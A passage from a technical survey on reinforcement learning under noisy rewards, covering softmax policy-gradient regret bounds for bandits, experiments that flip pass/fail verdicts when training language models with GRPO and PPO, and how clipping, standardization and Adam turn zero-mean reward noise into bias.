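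$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\log\left(1 + 2\alpha(\Delta+\alpha\sigma^2)\,n\right)}{2\alpha} + \frac{\Delta}{2\alpha(\Delta - \alpha\sigma^2)}$$

Lattimore proves this for $\sigma = 1$, adapting a proof by Baudry and colleagues. If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of its limit, $1/\alpha$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ then quadruples the failure term exactly and the leading term approximately, since the logarithm shrinks a little. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the bound gives:

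| $\sigma$ | Limit on $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ used | Leading term | Failure term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 96 | 20 | 116 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 329 | 80 | 409 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 385 | 56 | 440 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 397 | 83 | 480 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | – | – | no bound |

In the first two rows $\alpha$ is half its limit, and doubling the noise multiplies the total by 3.5. In the next two rows $\alpha$ stays at 0.01, and doubling the noise raises the total by only 9 per cent. At this learning rate the policy learns slowly even when rewards are accurate, so extra noise adds little. The last row keeps the learning rate that suited $\sigma = 1$, which is above the limit for this row, so the bound does not apply.

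The total of 116 can be below the Lai–Robbins value of 276 because the learning rate in the first row was chosen using the gap, whereas the Lai–Robbins bound is for algorithms that must work for every gap. Lattimore points out that as $\alpha$ approaches its limit very slowly, the regret approaches $\log(n)/(2\Delta)$ for $\sigma = 1$. This is a quarter of the Lai–Robbins value and the best possible when the gap is known.

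In practice the gap is rarely known. For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Baudry and colleagues show that a learning rate of $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$ keeps the regret over $n$ rounds at order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, whatever the gap. For a million rounds, this learning rate is about 0.004.

With discrete updates instead of the continuous approximation, the upper limit on the learning rate $\alpha$ depends on the mean squared difference between the reward and the baseline, so a poor baseline lowers the limit just as noise does. Averaging $K$ plays per update allows an $\alpha$ about $K$ times as large, but the same number of plays then gives only $1/K$ as many updates, so the leading regret term stays about the same.

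### Runs that stay on the wrong arm

Above the limit, a few unlucky rewards can make the better arm so improbable that the policy stops playing it for a very long time. Baudry and colleagues analyse an example in which the better arm pays +1 or −1, with average $\Delta$. The other arm always pays 0, so only plays of the better arm change the logits. If early losses push $Z$ down to about $-\log n$, the better arm has a probability of about $1/n$, and the policy may well not play it again in the remaining rounds.

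A rough calculation shows how often this happens. Once $p$ is small, each unit of lost reward lowers $Z$ by about $2\alpha$, so it takes a net loss of about $\log(n)/(2\alpha)$ to reach $-\log n$. For a random walk that rises by $\Delta$ per step on average, with variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of ever falling a distance $y$ below its starting point is about $e^{-2\Delta y/\sigma^2}$. The share of runs that fail in this way is therefore about

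$$n^{-\Delta/(\alpha\sigma^2)}$$

up to a constant factor. Each of them loses about $\Delta n$, so together they add a term of order $n^{1-\Delta/(\alpha\sigma^2)}$ to the average regret. This term grows with $n$ exactly when $\alpha$ exceeds $\Delta/\sigma^2$, the limit found above. Baudry and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly this exponent for the example, where $\sigma$ is close to 1.

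They also simulated two arms that each pay +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0, and counted the runs whose regret exceeded that of choosing at random. There were 10,000 runs for each learning rate. According to the formula, making a run four times as long should multiply the share of failed runs by $4^{-\Delta/\alpha}$. The last column applies this factor to the share observed after 5,000 rounds:

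| $\alpha$ | Failed after 5,000 rounds | Failed after 20,000 rounds | Predicted from the share at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% | 15.1% |

The prediction is close at every learning rate. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the exponent is only −0.2, so halving the share of failed runs takes 32 times as many rounds.

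Noise can change how fast regret grows with $n$, not just the constant factor. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the regret grows as $\log n$ when $\sigma = 1$. When $\sigma = 2$, the share of failed runs falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the average regret grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The gradient estimate is unbiased in both cases. In a failed run, the expected update still shifts probability towards the better arm, but its size is proportional to that arm's probability, which is so low that the update has almost no effect.

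### More than two arms

For $d$ arms, Jia and Ouyang prove in continuous time that the regret is logarithmic if

$$\alpha < \min_j \frac{2\Delta_j}{d\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between arm $j$ and the best arm. If the arms have different noise levels, $\sigma^2$ is the larger of the variances of arm $j$ and the best arm. For two arms this is again $\Delta/\sigma^2$. Baudry and colleagues had conjectured a threshold near $2\Delta/d$ for rewards between −1 and 1, and proved that the learning rate has to fall at least in inverse proportion to $d$ to guarantee logarithmic regret.

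Their proof uses the Lai–Robbins bound and an easy problem in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0 and all others always give $-\Delta$. Policy gradient's regret on this problem is about $\log(n)/\alpha$, regardless of the number of arms. But any algorithm that performs well on every problem must try each of the other arms often enough to rule it out, which adds regret proportional to their number. If $d$ is large and $\alpha$ is not correspondingly small, policy gradient explores too little on the easy problem and must do badly on some other problem. In a simulation with ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, about 30 per cent of runs failed at $\alpha = 0.5$, which is 25 times the conjectured threshold.

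A logarithmic regret bound can still be very large. Jia and Ouyang's bound has a leading term of about $(d-1)\log(n)/\alpha$, plus a term that is constant in $n$ but grows exponentially with $d$. With ten arms, gaps from 0.1 to 1, $\sigma = 1$ and a learning rate of half the limit, the constant term is about $4 \times 10^{14}$, so the bound gives no information about runs shorter than hundreds of trillions of rounds.

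An example by Lattimore shows that part of this reflects a real difficulty. It has a best arm, a second arm that is worse by a small $\Delta$, and on the order of $\log(n/\Delta)$ bad arms that are worse by 1. Only the first two arms have noisy rewards. As the bad arms lose probability, both good arms gain it, but whichever is ahead is played more often and gains faster. A small early lead therefore grows exponentially, and by the time the bad arms have negligible probability, one of the good arms has nearly all of it.

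The better arm's higher mean reward gives it an early lead proportional to $\Delta$ and would keep it ahead throughout if there were no noise. Noise gives one of the two arms a random lead proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the random lead is much larger, either arm is about equally likely to win. Lattimore proves for $\sigma = 1$ that the expected regret is then proportional to $\Delta n$, so a constant share of runs stays on the second-best arm for nearly all of the run. Avoiding this takes a learning rate of order $\Delta^2$ or less, far below the two-arm limit of $\Delta$ when the gap is small. For general $\sigma$ the same comparison gives $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$, so here too, doubling the noise reduces the limit to a quarter.

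This example is compatible with Jia and Ouyang's theorem because its number of arms grows with $\log n$. A term exponential in $d$ then becomes a power of $n$, so their bound allows linear regret. Lattimore believes that three arms are too few to produce the effect, and his simulations support this.

Lattimore also proves a guarantee for small learning rates. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, extends it from continuous time to ordinary updates with rewards between 0 and 1. If

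$$\alpha \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nd)}$$

then the regret is of order $d\log(d)\log(n)/\alpha$. Here $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps. When all gaps are equal, the limit is proportional to $\Delta$ instead of $\Delta^2$, apart from the logarithm. With ten arms, gaps from 0.1 to 1 and a million rounds, the permitted $\alpha$ is about 0.000005. Even with a constant factor of 1, the regret bound would be about 60 million, although no run of that length can lose more than a million. The theorem is therefore more useful for how regret scales than for choosing a learning rate.

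Baudry and colleagues found a gap in the proof of Mei and colleagues' result described earlier, a $1/t$ rate of convergence for a small constant learning rate, and repaired it for two arms. For more arms, Lattimore expects a corrected version of the argument to give regret that grows as some power of $\log n$. Logarithmic regret still holds at these learning rates, because Jia and Ouyang's theorem for ordinary updates covers them by a different proof.

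### Eventual convergence at any learning rate

*Small steps no more* proves convergence for any constant learning rate, so failed runs eventually recover. The formula for two arms is consistent with this, because the share of failed runs, $n^{-\Delta/(\alpha\sigma^2)}$, goes to zero for every $\alpha$, though more slowly than $1/n$ when $\alpha$ is above the limit. Each remaining failure has regret of about $\Delta n$, so the average regret then keeps growing as a power of $n$ even though every run eventually succeeds. Jia and Ouyang make the same distinction, noting that rare runs can prevent logarithmic expected regret at high learning rates.

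The simulations in *Small steps no more* illustrate how long recovery can take. They used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All runs converged quickly at $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 100$, one run recovered after a long period with almost no progress, and another was still stuck on a worse arm at the end. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, three runs were still stuck on a worse arm at the end.

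Jia and Ouyang's limit would be 7.5 for this problem, although the continuous-time approximation is poor for such large steps. The failures also depend on which arm the policy happens to try first, which can leave it stuck even if every reward is exact. At $\alpha = 100$, a single play of the second-best arm at the start, with its average reward of 0.05, raises its logit by 3.75 and lowers the others by 1.25 each, giving that arm a probability of about 98 per cent.

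High learning rates also have an advantage. The runs that found the best arm approached it much more closely at $\alpha = 1{,}000$ than at $\alpha = 1$, as the factor of $1/\alpha$ in the leading regret term suggests. Both Lattimore and *Small steps no more* therefore propose a learning rate that increases during training, the opposite of the decaying schedules in standard convergence theory. It would be low while noise can still decide which arm gets ahead, and higher once the best arm has a secure lead. Choosing when to raise it is difficult because the learner cannot observe whether the leading arm is the best.

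## Experiments that add random errors to rewards

Researchers measure the harm from reward errors by training a language model on altered verdicts and testing it with unaltered ones. Nearly all of these experiments flip pass/fail verdicts at a chosen rate. If the flips depend only on whether the answer is right, the expected gradient of plain REINFORCE keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor $J$.

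### A two-outcome model of training

*Rate or Fate?* analyzes how such flips affect a whole GRPO run. It treats each prompt as the two-action problem, with $p$ as the probability of a right answer. In a large group, the pass rate is close to $q = \text{FPR} + Jp$, so GRPO divides by a standard deviation close to $\sigma_v = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Right answers have a pass rate $J$ higher than wrong ones, so their average advantage is $J/\sigma_v$ higher.

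The expected gradient is $p(1-p)$ times this difference. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma_v}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here $t$ counts updates. The equation follows the average update and ignores the scatter around it.

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is positive, $p$ rises towards 1 from any starting point other than 0. If $J$ is zero, $p$ does not move systematically, and if $J$ is negative, $p$ falls towards 0. As long as $J$ is positive, then, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, a result summarized in the paper as "rate, not fate". The same holds when a prompt has several right and several wrong kinds of solution, although the right kind that was most likely at the start then displaces the others.

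The paper estimates that a grader with $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps. This is a fair guide for middling values of $p$, but the delay grows as $p$ approaches 1. With exact verdicts, nearly all responses to an almost-solved prompt pass, so $\sigma_v$ becomes small and dividing by it enlarges the few remaining differences. False negatives keep $\sigma_v$ from shrinking, so the shortfall $1-p$ falls as $1/t$ instead of the $1/t^2$ seen with exact verdicts. If the grader flips 20 per cent of verdicts in each direction ($J = 0.6$), raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about twice as long as with exact verdicts. Reaching 0.99 takes nearly four times as long, and reaching 0.9999 takes more than 30 times as long.

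### Results on programming tasks

The paper tests these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. The training set had 10,239 problems, and the grader ran each program against unit tests. The algorithm was GRPO, with eight responses per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. The table gives average accuracy on 594 other problems, on which the untrained model scored 12.8 per cent.

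| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ predicts the direction in every row. However, the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean ones when training stopped, so the experiment supports the claim about the rate of learning but does not settle the claim about its final outcome.

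At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation predicts this order, since for a prompt that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, $J/\sigma_v$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The paper instead links the result to its late-stage convergence rates, but the model was far from that stage. Those rates also imply the opposite order, because convergence is fastest when there are no false negatives.

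The equation assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the lead shrinks from 130 per cent to about 25 per cent. This is because, with a false-negative rate of 0.7, nearly three-quarters of the groups contain no pass and so give no gradient. The order reverses for prompts that the model solves more than half the time, so false positives should slow learning more on hard prompts and false negatives should slow it more on easy ones.

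The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much larger than the equation predicts. Accuracy should have fallen less than a third as fast as it rose in either run with $J = 0.3$, yet the model lost almost all of it. One possible cause is that the training software gave a reward of zero to any response over the length limit. If the responses grew longer during training, this would have added false negatives and pushed $J$ further below zero.

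### Flipping every verdict for a prompt

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) randomly selected questions and reversed the verdicts on all four of the model's responses to each one.

Such a flip reverses the question's gradient. It replaces $r$ with $1 - r$, which multiplies the reward by −1 and adds 1. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1, because it is added to every reward in the group, but leaves the factor of −1, so every advantage changes sign.

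If a share $f$ of the prompts is flipped at random, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

as Plesner and colleagues show for GRPO. The factor $1 - 2f$ equals $J$. At 40 per cent flips, 40 prompts out of a hundred push the wrong way at full strength and cancel 40 others, if their gradients are similar, which leaves the net effect of 20. The theory therefore predicts learning at a fifth of the normal speed.

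Lv and colleagues found much less harm than that. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose baseline is a second network's prediction of the reward, and used no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 75.85 per cent with exact verdicts and 72.02 per cent with the verdicts flipped on 40 per cent of the questions. Both runs levelled off within 150 steps. Training collapsed when 50 per cent were flipped, where $J$ is zero.

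The small loss at 40 per cent is weaker evidence about the grader than it seems, because the model needed little information about correctness to improve. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21 per cent, before the responses grew long enough to hit the length limit. They conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before this training, and that even a wrong answer can contain reasoning worth rewarding. A harder test of noise would use a task on which the model improves only when correct answers are rewarded.

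The result also depends on the model. Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated 40 per cent flips but learned more slowly than the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero on MATH-500 at 30 per cent flips. At that rate, $J$ is still 0.4, and the two-outcome model predicts only a delay.

### Flipping single responses

Lv and colleagues chose not to flip single responses because they expected such errors to slow convergence without much effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues compared the two designs and found that flips of single responses did more harm. They trained models with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each, using 374 for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each exercise had 16 responses. The table gives the best validation reward when 10 per cent of the verdicts were wrong, with the number of runs in brackets.

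| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact verdicts) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All verdicts for an exercise | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One unit test, for all 16 responses | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All verdicts for one response | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| A single verdict | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Errors shared by all 16 responses lower scores by about one point, while errors in single responses or verdicts lower them by three to five. Several entries come from a single run, but both models show the same gap.

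A likely reason is that the two kinds of flip have different effects on exercises the model has already mastered. Suppose all 16 responses are right and the reward is simply pass or fail. Exact verdicts then give no gradient, and neither does flipping the whole group, because the rewards are still all equal. But if each verdict flips separately with a probability of 10 per cent, 81 per cent of such groups contain at least one error. With exactly one error, the response marked wrong gets an advantage of −3.9 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. The resulting gradients cancel on average, because the error is equally likely to fall on any response, but they add variance to every update. As the model improves, it gets more groups entirely right, so this added variance grows during training.

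Plesner and colleagues also raised the share of wholly flipped exercises to 50 per cent for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. They averaged two late evaluations in each run, which avoids the optimism of picking the best score:

| Exercises flipped | $J$ | Late validation reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
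| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At 50 per cent flips, the runs ended on average below the untrained model's score of 0.487, although the theory predicts no systematic movement. The standard deviation between runs was 0.34. Responses without a code block received a fixed penalty that the flips did not affect, so this was not a pure test of $J = 0$. Individual runs can also drift even when the average drift is zero, and a run that has drifted to a poor policy gets no useful signal to bring it back.

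Plesner and colleagues varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately in another 25 runs, but these runs cannot show which kind of error is worse because each error applied to a whole group. A false-positive error on its own turned every verdict in the group into a pass, and a false-negative error on its own turned every verdict into a fail. Both make all the verdicts in a group the same, so swapping the two rates leaves the training signal practically unchanged.

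### Losses under random flips, with and without correction

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the verdicts on individual responses and tested whether correcting the rewards undoes the effect. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each verdict and divides the result by $J$. They trained small models on the GSM8K arithmetic problems with Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table gives final accuracy in per cent and the noise variance that remains in the corrected rewards, first for wrong answers and then for right ones. The noise variance is calculated from the error rates.

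| False-positive / false-negative rate | $J$ | Noise variance after correction | Qwen3-0.6B: flipped | Qwen3-0.6B: corrected | Llama-3.2-1B: flipped | Llama-3.2-1B: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.18 / 0.33 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.64 / 0.84 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 / 2.7 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
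| 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 24 / 25 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

With exact verdicts, the Qwen model reached 74.3 per cent and the Llama model 65.7 per cent.

The corrected runs come closest to a direct test of the result about zero-mean noise, because their reward errors average zero for right and wrong answers alike and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. For the Qwen model, the drop in score grows with the variance, as the theory predicts, from 2.6 points at the lowest noise level to 18 points at the highest. The Llama results fit less well, because three of the corrected runs scored 3 to 5 points higher than the run with exact verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce differences of this size.

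The correction also helps explain why the uncorrected runs scored lower. Dr. GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so the correction only multiplies the reward term in the update by $1/J$. Its gains, such as the rise from 53.0 to 68.5 per cent for the Llama model at $J = 0.5$, must come from larger steps or from more weight on the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

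The correction should have no effect in ordinary GRPO, and the results are consistent with this. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7 per cent without the correction and 75.4 per cent with it. It scored 78.4 per cent with exact verdicts. Accuracy rose to 77.9 per cent when El Mansouri and colleagues instead divided by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

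The same error rates affected other models very differently. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.3 and 0.4 lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2 to 24.9 per cent, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.8 to 52.6 per cent. In theory, the expected gradient shrinks by the same proportion for both models, so $J$ alone cannot predict the loss in accuracy.

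Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested the same correction and a second one that reweights the terms of the gradient. They report that both improved on uncorrected training across models and data sets, and that the second learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

Uncorrected errors in these experiments also reduced performance outside mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. But some of the errors depended on the format of the answer, so random flips may not explain the whole fall. Scores are also hard to compare exactly across studies. Plesner and colleagues found that in five of 12 cases, the model's technical report gave a higher score than Cai and colleagues measured after training on clean rewards,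 probably because the test conditions differed.

### How a delay becomes a lower score

If random flips only slow learning, the final score depends on whether training lasts long enough to make up for the delay. The two programming experiments fit this. The runs in *Rate or Fate?* passed through their problems twice, and at $J = 0.3$ they achieved only 23 to 40 per cent of the improvement that exact verdicts gave. Plesner and colleagues passed through a much smaller training set about 33 times, and at $J = 0.4$ their runs achieved 95 per cent of the improvement achieved without flips. The models, tasks and kinds of flip also differed, so the number of passes is probably not the only cause of the gap.

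A penalty for leaving the starting policy can make part of the loss permanent, which may be one reason why extra rollouts did not close the gap in the runs by Mitsuhashi and colleagues. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the end point for GRPO. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and training starts at a success probability of $p_0$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma_v}$$

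where $\sigma_v$ depends on the final $p$. They prove that for any positive $J$ the end point is better than the starting policy but worse than with exact verdicts.

The loss depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose training starts at $p_0 = 0.5$ and 20 per cent of verdicts flip in each direction. With $\beta = 2$, training ends at $p = 0.76$ if the verdicts are exact and 0.65 with the flips. With $\beta = 0.1$, both end above 0.9999. When the penalty is weak, flips should therefore reduce $p$ only slightly if the model can adjust each prompt separately. In a real network the prompts share parameters, so the penalty may restrict the model more than this calculation suggests.

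Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero at positive $J$, and neither a short run nor a penalty explains such a collapse. The model may already have been unstable. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, its validation reward with exact verdicts peaked at 0.658 and then dropped to 0.505. With the verdicts flipped on 10 per cent of exercises, it ended at 0.542. Added variance can make an unstable run collapse, which an equation for the average update does not capture.

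Part of the loss that El Mansouri and colleagues measured may come from their training set-up. Their main experiments left out clipping, which PPO and GRPO normally use to remove the incentive to change a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected noisy result by about 6 points. The random errors studied by Egashira and colleagues mostly caused delays, but Gupta and Joshi note that one model, OLMo, ended lower when the grader rejected half of its right answers.

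### Limits of the design

These experiments are related to the zero-mean result but don't test it directly, because random flips have a nonzero average error for any given answer. The errors are also bounded, which rules out the rare, very large errors that slow convergence most. In one illustration, Plesner and colleagues added noise directly to the reward while searching for the minimum of a two-dimensional test function. Some noisy runs left the valley where they started and moved towards the minimum, while the runs with exact rewards stayed near their starting points. These were single runs on a toy problem, with group-normalised advantages.

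None of the language-model experiments used plain REINFORCE either. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that the errors change, and clipping treats a reversed advantage differently from the original. Plesner and colleagues show that the factor $1-2f$ holds only while token probabilities stay within the clipping range. Outside it, the expected update pushes them back towards the range even with 50 per cent flips. Many training programs also use Adam, which rescales gradients, so shrinking the gradient by a factor $J$ need not shrink the steps by the same factor.

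Most of the models are Qwen models, and most of the tasks are mathematics or short programs. In earlier work that Plesner and colleagues cite, Qwen models improved even when trained on incorrect rewards, so their tolerance of flips may not carry over to other models. On graduate-level science questions, the only test outside these subjects, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.600 with exact verdicts and 0.603 with verdicts flipped on 30 per cent of the questions. The model already scored 0.540 before this training, and each setting had one run.

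The errors are also independent of what the model writes, and most of the designs redraw them at random each time, unlike the mistakes in an answer key, which stay fixed. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes the claim that training with automatic graders tolerates noisy data, but it concerns fixed mistakes like those in an answer key.

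## Training algorithms that turn zero-mean noise into bias

Zero-mean noise cancels in the expected gradient because the REINFORCE update is linear in the rewards. Most programs that train language models include a nonlinear step, such as capping the rewards, dividing them by their spread, cutting off the objective once the policy has moved too far, or rescaling the finished gradient. A nonlinear step can affect one large error differently from the nine small ones that would cancel it, so errors that average zero before the step need not average zero after it.

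Suppose a policy chooses between a steady answer and an erratic answer with probability 0.5 each, and both have a true reward of 0. The grader always gives the steady answer 0. It gives the erratic answer +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, which averages zero. If $\theta$ is the logit of the erratic answer, the score (the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$) is 0.5 for the erratic answer and −0.5 for the steady one. A plain REINFORCE estimate from one rollout is then 4.5 with probability 0.05, −0.5 with probability 0.45, and 0 otherwise. These estimates average zero, so on average the policy does not learn to prefer either answer.

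### Clipped and standardized rewards

Clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 turns the +9 into +1 and leaves the −1 unchanged. The erratic answer's average reward becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the expected gradient becomes 0.25 × (−0.8) = −0.2. The policy therefore learns to avoid an answer that is as good as the alternative. A larger batch does not help, because clipping changes each reward before the average is taken.

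Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a similar effect. In a group of two, the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however far apart they are. When the group contains one answer of each kind, the erratic answer has the higher reward one time in ten, so its expected advantage is again −0.8. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give it an advantage of +4.5 one time in ten and −0.5 the other nine, which averages to zero.

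Standardized pairs train the policy to win comparisons, which can conflict with earning a high average reward even when one answer has a higher true reward. If the erratic answer has a true reward of 1 and an error of +18 one time in ten and −2 otherwise, it still loses nine comparisons out of ten to an answer worth 0.

In very large groups, the standard deviation is nearly constant across groups, so dividing by it does little more than rescale the gradient. But the bias can shrink slowly as group size increases. In the original example, the expected gradient is −0.20 with pairs, −0.26 with groups of eight, and about −0.03 with groups of 64. It grows in magnitude at first because half of all pairs contain the same answer twice and so contribute nothing to the gradient.

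Symmetric noise is less harmful. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. In a pair with one of each, the right answer's expected advantage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With exact rewards the advantage is 1. It falls to 0.84 for $\sigma = 0.5$, to 0.52 for $\sigma = 1$ and to 0.28 for $\sigma = 2$. Clipping the rewards to between −1 and 1 instead would shrink the difference between the two average rewards from 1 to 0.61 at $\sigma = 1$.

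The sign survives in both cases, but under standardization the shrinkage depends on the prompt. In a large group where a share $p$ of the answers is right, the noise multiplies the lead of right answers by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+\sigma^2}}$$

For $\sigma = 1$ this is 0.45 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.10 at $p = 0.99$. Noise therefore shifts weight away from very easy and very hard prompts, which can change the direction of the total update when prompts share parameters. Only an additive error shared by the whole group does not have this effect.

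### Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. After the first step, the policy in training is no longer the one that generated the responses. The algorithms account for this by multiplying the advantage $A$ by the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its old one. They also limit how much the objective can gain from moving the ratio:

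$$\min(\rho A,\; cA), \qquad c = \text{the value in } [1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon] \text{ closest to } \rho$$

A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Now let the advantage be pure noise, $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. For $+a$ the minimum is $a$ times the smaller of $\rho$ and $c$, and for $-a$ it is $-a$ times the larger. The average is

$$\frac{a}{2}\big[\min(\rho,c) - \max(\rho,c)\big] = -\frac{a}{2}\,|\rho - c|$$

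With $a = 1$ and $\rho = 1.5$, for example, the two values are 1.2 and −1.5, and their average is −0.15. Without the limit, they would be 1.5 and −1.5, which average to zero. With the limit, the average is zero while $\rho$ is inside the range and falls as $\rho$ moves further outside it, so the expected gradient pulls the ratio back. This calculation assumes that the response's own reward has not yet affected $\rho$, which is the case when a program splits a batch into parts and uses each part once.

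This pull may favour tokens that are already likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) calls it a clipping bias and argues that it amplifies habits the model acquired before reinforcement learning. The paper's slides give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit acts on it, and that limit pushes the probability up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) compares this token with one at 0.5, which can hit both limits, 0.4 and 0.6.

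The argument leaves out the limits on the other tokens. With only two actions, at probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, a rise in the likelier one to 0.95 cuts the other to a third of its old probability. The other's lower limit then pushes it back up, which brings the likelier one down. An asymmetry remains, but it is smaller than the example suggests. Large falls in the likelier action's probability meet twice the resistance of large rises, because both actions' limits push it back up once it falls below 0.68, while only the other action's limit can push it down when it rises.

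Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a bias of this kind in a bandit with two equally good arms. GRPO drifted towards whichever arm was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

### Optimizers that rescale the gradient

Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. On the first step, that average contains only the current gradient, so the division leaves only the gradient's sign. In the example with the erratic answer, a single-rollout update moves $\theta$ up by the learning rate $\alpha$ with probability 0.05 and down by $\alpha$ with probability 0.45, an average change of $-0.4\alpha$.

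The bias soon becomes small. Without momentum, and with the common weight of 0.001 on each new squared gradient, a +9 error raises its own divisor by less than 1 per cent. The average step is then about $-0.002\alpha$, although individual steps are typically about as large as $\alpha$.

Throughout training, noise also enlarges Adam's running average of squared gradients, so Adam takes shorter steps even if the average gradient stays the same. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 at $p = 0.5$, the average gradient is 0.25. The root-mean-square estimate is 0.35 with exact rewards and 0.61 with noise of +1 or −1, so the average step falls from about $0.71\alpha$ to $0.41\alpha$. In a model with many parameters, steps shrink more for parameters with noisier gradients, which changes the direction of the average step as well as its length.

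Many programs also cap the length of the gradient. In the erratic-answer example, a cap of 1 reduces the estimate of 4.5 to 1 and leaves −0.5 unchanged, so the average falls from zero to −0.175. Averaging over a batch before the cap or the division reduces the bias, because the mean of many skewed errors is smaller and more symmetric than a single error.

### Best-of-several and risk-sensitive objectives

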